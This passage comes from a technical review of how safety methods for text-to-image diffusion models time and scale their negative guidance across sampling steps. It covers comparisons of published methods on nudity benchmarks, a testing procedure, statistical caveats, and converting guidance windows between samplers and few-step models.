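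where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Identical embeddings give 5 steps, embeddings at right angles give 7, and opposite embeddings give 9. The rule can therefore never choose fewer than 5 steps or more than 9. In a 50-step run, the filter stops between t = 900 and t = 820, and the original prompt takes over for the rest of the run.

This early handover affects how to interpret the window tests in Safety-Guided Flow, where SAFREE was always on. If those runs used this rule, the original prompt had returned before the shortest window closed at t = 0.8, so a weakened prompt can't explain why it was safe to stop the other guidance at that point.

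Yoon and colleagues also tested the filter with and without the step rule, which limits the filter to a few steps. Adding the rule raised attack success on P4D from 41.7% to 46.1%, a modest loss of safety. When they also used a component that reduces unsafe features inside the network, adding the rule improved both safety and FID.

Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, use the opening steps to measure risk. During the first 10 of 50 steps, they apply no safety guidance. They compare the direction in which the prompt moves the noise prediction with the direction for each unsafe concept, average the cosine similarity over the 10 steps and take the highest average as the risk. Guidance begins at step 11 (step 7 of 30) with strength

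4 × risk × mask

The mask limits guidance to the 10% of the image's elements that respond most strongly to the unsafe concepts. Later in the run, the factor of 4 drops to 1, which weakens guidance without turning it off. Guidance never turns on if the risk is zero or negative.

Averaged over four classifiers, 25% of SP-Guard's images for Ring-A-Bell were unsafe, compared with 34% for the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion. On MMA-Diffusion, SP-Guard did worse, with 49% unsafe compared with 42%. SP-Guard kept ordinary pictures much closer to normal quality, with an FID of 20.8 compared with 33.9. Yu and Moon varied the strength and shape of the schedule but not the length of the measuring period, so it is unknown how much waiting 10 steps hurts the results.

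A vision-language model can also write the negative prompt during the run. Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, show such a model the predicted clean image at ten points in a 50-step run, four of them close together near the start. Negative guidance is off until the first query, after about 5 steps, equivalent to about step 4 of a 30-step run. Each answer replaces the previous negative prompt, and negative guidance stops if the model finds nothing to remove. The last answer applies to the final steps.

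At a strength of 15, a constant negative prompt was safer than the mid-run prompts, with an attack success rate on P4D of 5.3% rather than 22.5%. But the mid-run prompts had a much lower FID on 100 ordinary captions (13 rather than 136), most likely because the vision-language model usually found nothing to suppress. With mid-run prompts, each picture took about 30 seconds instead of 12.

Chang and colleagues conclude that their method beats every constant setting when safety and fidelity are considered together, but their figures don't support this for the safest settings. No mid-run setting got below 8.6% on P4D, while constant prompts reached 5.3% and 0%. Chang and colleagues also see an advantage in dropping a word once its target has disappeared, but when Golan and colleagues dropped earlier words, familiar objects tended to return.

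*SafeGuide* uses reinforcement learning to train a policy network that sets the timing and strength of guidance based on the prompt's meaning and the phase of the run. Guidance follows a bell-shaped schedule, rising to a single peak and then fading. For illustration, a bell centred on step 8 of 30 with a spread of 3 steps would have 7% of its peak strength at step 1 and 61% at steps 5 and 11. The curve avoids sudden jumps, but because it has only one peak, guidance can't fade out and then return if the risk rises again.

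*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) is an add-on for existing safety methods such as SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion. At each step, it compares the current noise predictions to determine whether to suppress the unsafe content directly, suppress it while protecting the rest of the prompt, or return control to the underlying method, which still provides some protection.

Adding the method to SAFREE lowered attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 60.1% to 16.7%. One stage of the method sets how strongly and for how long the correction acts. Replacing that stage with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate to 49.2%, the largest increase among five such tests. Because the replacement changed both strength and duration, the result doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

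The table gives step numbers for a 30-step run, converted from 50 steps.

| Method | Evidence | Guidance turns on | Guidance turns off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | Noise predictions at each step | Weak from step 1, strong once p rises | Fades when p falls |
| Concept Removal Guidance | Noise predictions at each step | At any step with a score above τ | At any step with a score at or below τ |
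| SAFREE | Prompt | Step 1 | After steps 3 to 5 |
| SP-Guard | Noise predictions in the opening steps | Step 7, if the risk is above zero | Weakens later but stays on |
| Mid-run negative prompts | Predicted clean image | About step 4 | When a query finds nothing to remove |
| *SafeGuide* | Prompt and phase of the run | Rises towards a learned peak | Fades after the peak |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | Noise predictions at each step | At any step | Returns to the underlying method |

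### Evidence that arrives too late

A rule that depends on accumulating evidence may act too late, as may a system that relies on a detector. In Dynamic Negative Guidance, the delay depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the evidence multiplies p by 1.5 at every step from step 3 of 30 onwards. With a prior of 0.01, p needs ten steps to pass 0.5, at about step 13, while with a prior of 0.1 it needs four, at about step 7. Ordinary negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 stopped working after step 11, so the prior could determine whether guidance succeeds.

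The odds partly compensate for a late start because the weight grows as p approaches 1. But the required push grows too, as in the two-cluster example, and errors in p do the most damage when the push is late and very strong.

Chang and colleagues found that the constant prompt was safer at equal strength, which may be because waiting reduced safety. The vision-language model could also have missed unsafe content or chosen words that were too narrow.

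### Looking ahead

One response is to judge the predicted final image instead of what the picture already shows. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) run a classifier on the predicted clean image and use the result to adjust the text embedding. In Choi and colleagues' tests, this method's attack success rate was about the same as a constant negative prompt's on P4D (33%) and higher on MMA-Diffusion (58%). Using the predicted image is therefore not enough by itself, perhaps because early predictions are too vague for a classifier.

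Choi and colleagues look ahead without a classifier by comparing the predicted clean images for the positive, negative and empty prompts. This comparison gives the current-step term of their presence score, and the factor k sets that term's weight. Raising k from 2 to 16, with τ/k held constant, lowered attack success from 12.6% to 2.6% on P4D and from 39.0% to 16.4% on MMA-Diffusion, while the FID hardly changed. Raising k further brought no consistent gain.

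The name "look-ahead" overstates what this term does, because the term uses the same three noise predictions as the rest of the method. Dividing the weight formula through by k shows that k mainly controls how much the evidence from earlier steps counts, with a larger k giving it less weight. The improvement from raising k from 2 to 16 therefore shows that the rule works better when it responds to the current step than when it relies on accumulated evidence, but not that it can detect content before the predictions show any trace of it.

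The score can still respond early when the prompt describes the unwanted content. The positive and negative predictions may then be close at step 1, before any recognisable picture exists, because the network makes similar predictions for similar prompts. The method could therefore act against adversarial prompts as early as a fixed early window does. The early predictions are much less useful for detecting an unsafe picture that happens to come from a harmless prompt.

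It is still unclear how reliable the score is at those early steps. Choi and colleagues found that it rose with a nudity detector's rating of the finished picture, but in that test they added up the evidence from the whole run. A more relevant test would compare the score after 3, 5 and 10 steps with the content of a picture finished without guidance.

A system can also apply guidance from the start and reduce it if the developing image appears harmless. Dynamic Negative Guidance does this when the prior is set to 0.5, which makes the weight start at λ₀. This will change some harmless images, which matters less to a safety service than to someone removing a single object.

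## Testing a schedule and moving it to another model

Every published window comes from a particular model, sampler and set of prompts, so anyone who adopts one should test it on the system that will run it. The test has to detect both unwanted content that gets through and damage to pictures that needed no guidance.

### A test procedure

1. Keep everything fixed except the schedule: the model, sampler, number of steps, guidance scale, image size and seeds. If the sampler adds fresh noise, use the same added noise in every run. Save the program's list of timesteps.
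2. Collect prompts that tend to produce the unwanted content. For nudity, the usual test sets are Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiff, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. Collect harmless prompts as well, including some close to the unwanted subject, such as "swimmers on a beach". Set half of each group aside.
3. Generate every picture once without negative guidance and once with guidance at every step, as reference points.
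4. Vary the start with guidance on until the end, then the stop, then the strength.
5. Compare the best few windows at equal strength per step and again at equal total strength.
6. For each schedule, record the share of unsafe pictures, the likeness to the unguided picture, and the results on harmless prompts.
7. Run the chosen schedule and both references on the prompts set aside. The best of many windows is often partly lucky, and new prompts show how much of its lead remains.

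Testing every combination of five starts and three stops on 79 prompts, with three seeds each, requires 3,555 pictures. At the 3.2 seconds per picture that Kim and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating them takes a little over three hours.

Either comparison in step 5 can mislead on its own. A longer window may do better at equal strength per step only because its total strength is higher, and may do worse at equal total strength only because each step is too weak. If the same window does better in both comparisons, it is the clear choice. If not, the next step is to test the longer window at several per-step strengths between those used in the two comparisons.

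Kim and colleagues equalised the total, measured as strength multiplied by the window's length in t. This is a poor measure for a negative prompt because a change in the noise prediction has more direct effect at early steps. Under the deterministic sampler's weights, steps 1 to 15 of 30 have about 2.4 times the total direct effect of steps 5 to 15, so the longer window would need about 42% of the shorter window's strength to match its effect.

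FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss a change that turns each picture into a different but equally realistic one. Likeness to the unguided picture should therefore be measured separately, for example with LPIPS, a distance between two pictures that is 0 when they are identical. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, Choi and Yoon (2026) applied Safety-Guided Flow to an 8-step version of FLUX and compared its pictures for 100 harmless captions with the unguided ones. The average LPIPS was 0.341, the second largest of the seven methods they tested, yet the FID on 1,000 captions was almost the same with guidance (62.2) as without it (62.3).

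Choi and Yoon's own method had a distance of only 0.002, partly because a filter turns the guidance off for prompts it classifies as low-risk. Any system with such a filter should be tested on the harmless prompts with the filter on and off, because testing only with it on would mostly measure the filter.

### How many pictures are enough

On Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE had an attack success rate of 0.127 with Safe Denoiser and 0.051 with Safety-Guided Flow. Kim and colleagues used 79 prompts from an original set of 285. With one picture per prompt, the rates match 10 and 4 unsafe pictures (10/79 = 0.127 and 4/79 = 0.051), so the 59.8% drop they describe is a difference of six pictures.

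The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true rate even when counts are small. For x unsafe pictures out of n, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Method | Unsafe pictures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 7.0% to 21.8% |
| SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow | 4 of 79 | 5.1% | 2.0% to 12.3% |

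The intervals overlap, but the methods could still differ in safety, so we also need an interval for the difference between them. If we treat the two sets of pictures as independent, that interval runs from 1.6 percentage points in favour of Safe Denoiser to 17.2 points in favour of Safety-Guided Flow. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.16. If the two methods were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

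Both methods ran on the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more informative. If Safe Denoiser also failed on the four prompts where Safety-Guided Flow failed, then Safety-Guided Flow did better on six prompts and worse on none. Chance would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time. If the four were different prompts, the split would be 10 to 4, and the figure would be 18%. The published totals fit both cases, which is a good reason to save the result for every prompt and seed.

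Safety-Guided Flow also had lower rates of unsafe pictures on the other test sets. On UnlearnDiff, the rates correspond to 24 unsafe pictures out of 116 for Safe Denoiser and 19 for Safety-Guided Flow, a difference that chance could also easily produce. On MMA-Diffusion, they correspond to 469 and 423 out of 1,000, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Together, the results favour Safety-Guided Flow, mainly because of MMA-Diffusion, but Ring-A-Bell alone doesn't show that it is safer than Safe Denoiser. Ring-A-Bell's 79 prompts are enough to detect a larger effect, such as the drop from 22 unsafe pictures to 4 when Safety-Guided Flow was added to SAFREE.

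A tester would need about 220 independent pictures per schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 12.7% and 5.1%. Running each of the 79 prompts with three seeds would give 237 pictures, but these would provide less information than pictures from 237 different prompts, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

A result of zero also needs a confidence interval. A schedule that produces no unsafe pictures in 79 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 attempts, the limit drops to 0.3%.

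For a single prompt, the number of seeds matters most. Görgün and colleagues ran selected concepts with 1,000 seeds, then repeatedly drew smaller samples to see when the insertion curves became stable. They chose 100 seeds because more seeds stabilized few additional curves.

### One detector and one cut-off

These attack success rates also depend on NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. Kim and colleagues count a picture as unsafe if NudeNet gives it a nudity probability above 0.6, so pictures that score 0.59 and 0.61 are counted differently even if a person would see no difference between them.

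The reported average probability, which has no cut-off, fell on Ring-A-Bell from 0.169 with Safe Denoiser to 0.133 with Safety-Guided Flow. That is a drop of 21%, compared with 60% for the attack success rate. Part of the apparent advantage may therefore come from pictures whose scores fell from just above the cut-off to just below it. Reporting the rate at several cut-offs, such as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, would show whether the ranking holds. People could then check the pictures that score between 0.4 and 0.8.

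NudeNet also selected the pictures in the negation set, so the guidance pushes away from the kind of nudity that NudeNet detects. If NudeNet fails to detect another kind, that kind may be absent from the negation set and won't be counted in the final score.

Choi and Yoon avoided this overlap in their main tests by guiding the sampler with one detector and evaluating the pictures with another, NudeNet. When they used NudeNet for guidance, they evaluated the pictures with two general vision-language models, LLaVA and GPT-4o. Safety was similar with either detector guiding the sampler. GPT-4o refused to score some pictures, and Choi and Yoon counted every refusal as unsafe. They also used a cut-off of 0.5 for GPT-4o, so its rates aren't directly comparable with NudeNet's.

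### Recognising what went wrong

You can often learn more from the pictures than from the rates, because different mistakes leave different signs. In the table, "documented" means a study or tutorial described the sign, sometimes in only one or two examples, and "inferred" means the sign follows from how guidance works. Step numbers refer to a 30-step run.

| Failure | Signs | Basis | What to try |
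|---|---|---|---|
| Started too early | The layout or the main subject changes | Documented | Start later, or limit guidance to the object's region |
| Used only in the first few steps | The object named in the negative prompt appears (reverse activation) | Documented in two examples | Keep guidance on until at least step 10 |
| Started too late | The object is intact and only details have changed | Documented | Start earlier |
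| Stopped too soon | The object fades from the predicted clean image, then returns | Inferred | Stop later |
| Example-image guidance on too long | Nudity returns, or the picture loses quality | Documented at high strength | Stop earlier or reduce the strength |
| Too strong | Oversaturated colours, artefacts, or a picture that no longer fits the prompt | Documented | Reduce the strength |
| Too weak | Adversarial prompts still produce unsafe pictures | Documented | Increase the strength |
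| Wrong words | The object survives every start, stop and strength, while other things may change | Inferred | Name what the picture actually shows |

An object can remain in the image because the negative prompt starts too late or because it is badly worded. Running the negative prompt at every step can distinguish the two causes. If the object disappears, the original start was too late. If it stays even at a higher strength, the wording is more likely the problem, unless the positive prompt asks for the object.

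Choi and colleagues say in their work on Concept Removal Guidance that too much negative guidance causes artefacts and drift from the prompt. Excessive strength is easy to overlook in a safety test because it can improve the attack success rate. Choi and Yoon found an example in Differential Vector Erasure, which steers pictures from an unwanted concept towards an opposite one, such as from "nudity" to "dressed".

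Raising this method's strength from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 41.8% to 29.1%. But the pictures' score on HPS v2, an automatic estimate of how much people would like a picture for a given prompt, fell from 0.261 to 0.220, barely above the 0.218 for unrelated photographs paired with the same prompts. For a violent prompt about a man holding a gun on the subway, the method replaced the gun with something like a branch at strength 1.0 but produced an unrelated outdoor scene at 1.5.

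### Moving a window to another sampler

A step number has no fixed meaning outside the run that produced it. Görgün and colleagues used 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 40 for SDXL, so ten completed steps brought the first model to t = 800 and the second to t = 750. Uneven spacing causes larger shifts. To move a window, match the noise level instead:

1. Find the noise-to-signal ratio r at the first and last steps of the original window. For a diffusion model, r = √(1 − ᾱ)/√ᾱ.
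2. List r for every step of the new sampler. Flow models usually mix the picture and the noise in the proportions 1 − t and t, so for them r = t/(1 − t), which gives t = r/(1 + r).
3. Choose the steps whose values are closest to the original ones.

The default window for negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 starts at t = 833, where r is about 5.95, and ends at t = 500, where r is about 1.6. In a flow model, these ratios correspond to t = 0.86 and t = 0.62.

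| Sampler | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 30 evenly spaced steps | 5 | 15 |
| Stable Diffusion, 50 evenly spaced steps | 8 | 25 |
| Stable Diffusion, 30 steps with Karras spacing | 7 | 14 |
| Flow model, 28 evenly spaced steps | 5 | 12 |
| Flow model, 28 steps shifted towards high noise | 10 | 19 |

Karras spacing, an option in many image programs, places steps at equal intervals of the seventh root of r. The shifted flow sampler in the last row uses t = 3u/(1 + 2u), where u falls evenly from 1 to 0, so it takes more of its steps at high noise.

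Keeping the old step numbers after switching from even to Karras spacing would change the negative prompt's strength as well as its timing. With a deterministic sampler, the total direct effect of a constant negative prompt is proportional to the fall in r across the window. That fall is about 4.5 for steps 5 to 15 with even spacing and for steps 7 to 14 with Karras spacing. For steps 5 to 15 with Karras spacing, the fall would be 6.9, about 50% more, and the window would start at roughly t = 900.

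Converting a schedule between samplers for the same model is fairly reliable, because the network receives the same noise levels in both runs. A schedule converted for a different model is only a first guess, because models differ in resolution and in how they compress images. A large, smooth shape stays visible under more noise when it covers more elements of the grid being denoised. Training also affects when a concept becomes fixed in the image.

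A window moved to a flow model by matching noise levels needs testing because it could start too late. If the sampler is shifted towards high noise, the matched window falls later in the run, but the image is generally settled after a smaller share of the steps in flow models than in diffusion models.

You can measure the window again by repeating the test procedure with starts earlier and later than the converted one. The old strength may not suit the new model, so it needs retesting too. It also helps to check whether the new model runs classifier-free guidance. Choi and Yoon point out that FLUX models do not run it explicitly, so an ordinary negative prompt has no second prediction to replace unless the software adds one.

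### Models that finish in a few steps

Developers train some models to finish in one to eight steps, usually by having them imitate a slower model. With so few steps, there is little room to delay the negative prompt. A run with four evenly spaced steps makes predictions at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In Stable Diffusion 2, negative prompts stopped working once t fell below about 0.63. If the same limit applied here, the negative prompt could start only at step 1 or 2, and in a one-step model it could start only at step 1.

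Because such models also often run without classifier-free guidance, Guo and Du designed an alternative, Value Sign Flip (VSF). It puts the positive and negative prompts into the same attention computation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

softmax(Q(K⁺ ⊕ K⁻)ᵀ/√d) · (V⁺ ⊕ −αV⁻)

The symbol ⊕ joins two lists, the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative prompts, and α sets the strength. If the word "wheels" has a weight of 0.3 in an image region, the layer subtracts 0.3α times that word's value from the region's output. The subtraction grows with the weight, so VSF adjusts how much it subtracts across steps, layers and regions without a preset window.

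Guo and Du, who presented the method at ICLR 2026, tested it on 200 difficult prompt pairs with two seeds each. The negative prompt usually named an essential part of the main object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A vision-language model judged whether the part was absent, whether the main object was present, and how good the picture looked. The comparison included NASA and NAG, two other methods for few-step models that compute the attention outputs for the two prompts separately and combine them at a fixed strength.

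| Method | Part absent | Main object present | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| NAG, tuned for removal | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.867 |
| VSF, tuned for quality | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, tuned for removal | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Classifier-free guidance, 28 steps | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

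The quality setting scores only 4 points higher than NASA on removal, with a margin of error of about 7 points, but its pictures look much better. The removal setting has a clear lead over NASA, though it loses the main object in 13% of pictures. Even that setting leaves the unwanted part in almost half of its pictures, so it is too weak to be the only safeguard against unsafe content. People also labelled 20 pictures per method and found the unwanted part absent in 55% of those from VSF's quality setting, 25% from the tuned version of NAG and 15% from NASA.

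Guo and Du did not vary the starting step, but Choi and Yoon ran a limited test of this kind. Their method, VESFlow, changes the velocity that a flow model predicts. At each step, a classifier estimates g, the probability that the predicted clean image is unsafe, and the method adds

λ · t/(1 − t) · (gradient of g)/(1 − g)

to the velocity. The sampler moves the image against the velocity, so the addition steers it towards a lower g. The correction grows as g approaches 1. It is also strongest near the start, where t is close to 1, and Choi and Yoon cap the time factor so that it doesn't become infinite.

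The tests used an 8-step version of FLUX and a 4-step model derived from it with MeanFlow, a technique in which the model predicts the average velocity over a whole step. The table gives attack success rates for nudity on 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 400 MMA-Diffusion prompts, with one fixed seed.

| Method | 8 steps, Ring-A-Bell | 8 steps, MMA-Diffusion | 4 steps, Ring-A-Bell | 4 steps, MMA-Diffusion |
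|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.6% | 66.5% | 70.9% | 41.7% |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| VESFlow from step 2 | 58.2% | – | 26.6% | – |

Skipping the first step removed most of the benefit in the 8-step model. Choi and Yoon take this as support for early guidance, but skipping that step also lowers the total guidance strength. With evenly spaced steps and their settings for the 8-step model, the time factor is 50 at step 1, 6.5 at step 2 and 2.9 at step 3, so the first step accounts for about 79% of the total over the run. A fairer test would increase λ in the later steps until the totals matched.

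With 4 steps, starting guidance at step 2 still reduced unsafe pictures from 56 to 21 out of 79, compared with 12 when guidance included the first step. Starting at step 2 also avoids degrading harmless pictures. In the 8-step model with the risk filter off, the strongest guidance raised the FID from 62.3 to 67.5 when it started at step 1, but left it at 61.5 when it started at step 2.

Safety-Guided Flow did little in these models, although it worked well in 50-step runs. Choi and Yoon note that its early window, from t = 1.0 to 0.8, leaves no step to modify in a 4-step run. (With evenly spaced steps, at most the first would fall in that window.) They therefore also tried applying the method over the whole run and adjusted its strength.

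The sampler caused a further problem. Safety-Guided Flow's published code adds fresh noise after each correction, and an 8-step run has too few steps left to remove it. On Ring-A-Bell, the version with the most added noise had an attack success rate of 81.0%, worse than no protection. The rate was 72.2% with less added noise and 60.8% with none. Anyone who moves a method to a faster model should therefore test both the window and how the sampler continues after each correction.

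VESFlow was less effective against violence, with attack success rates of 42.8% in the 8-step model and 49.6% in the 4-step model. Its attack success rate also rose as Choi and Yoon increased the number of steps, while methods that rely on many small corrections tended to improve. A change in the number of steps alone is therefore enough reason to repeat the test.
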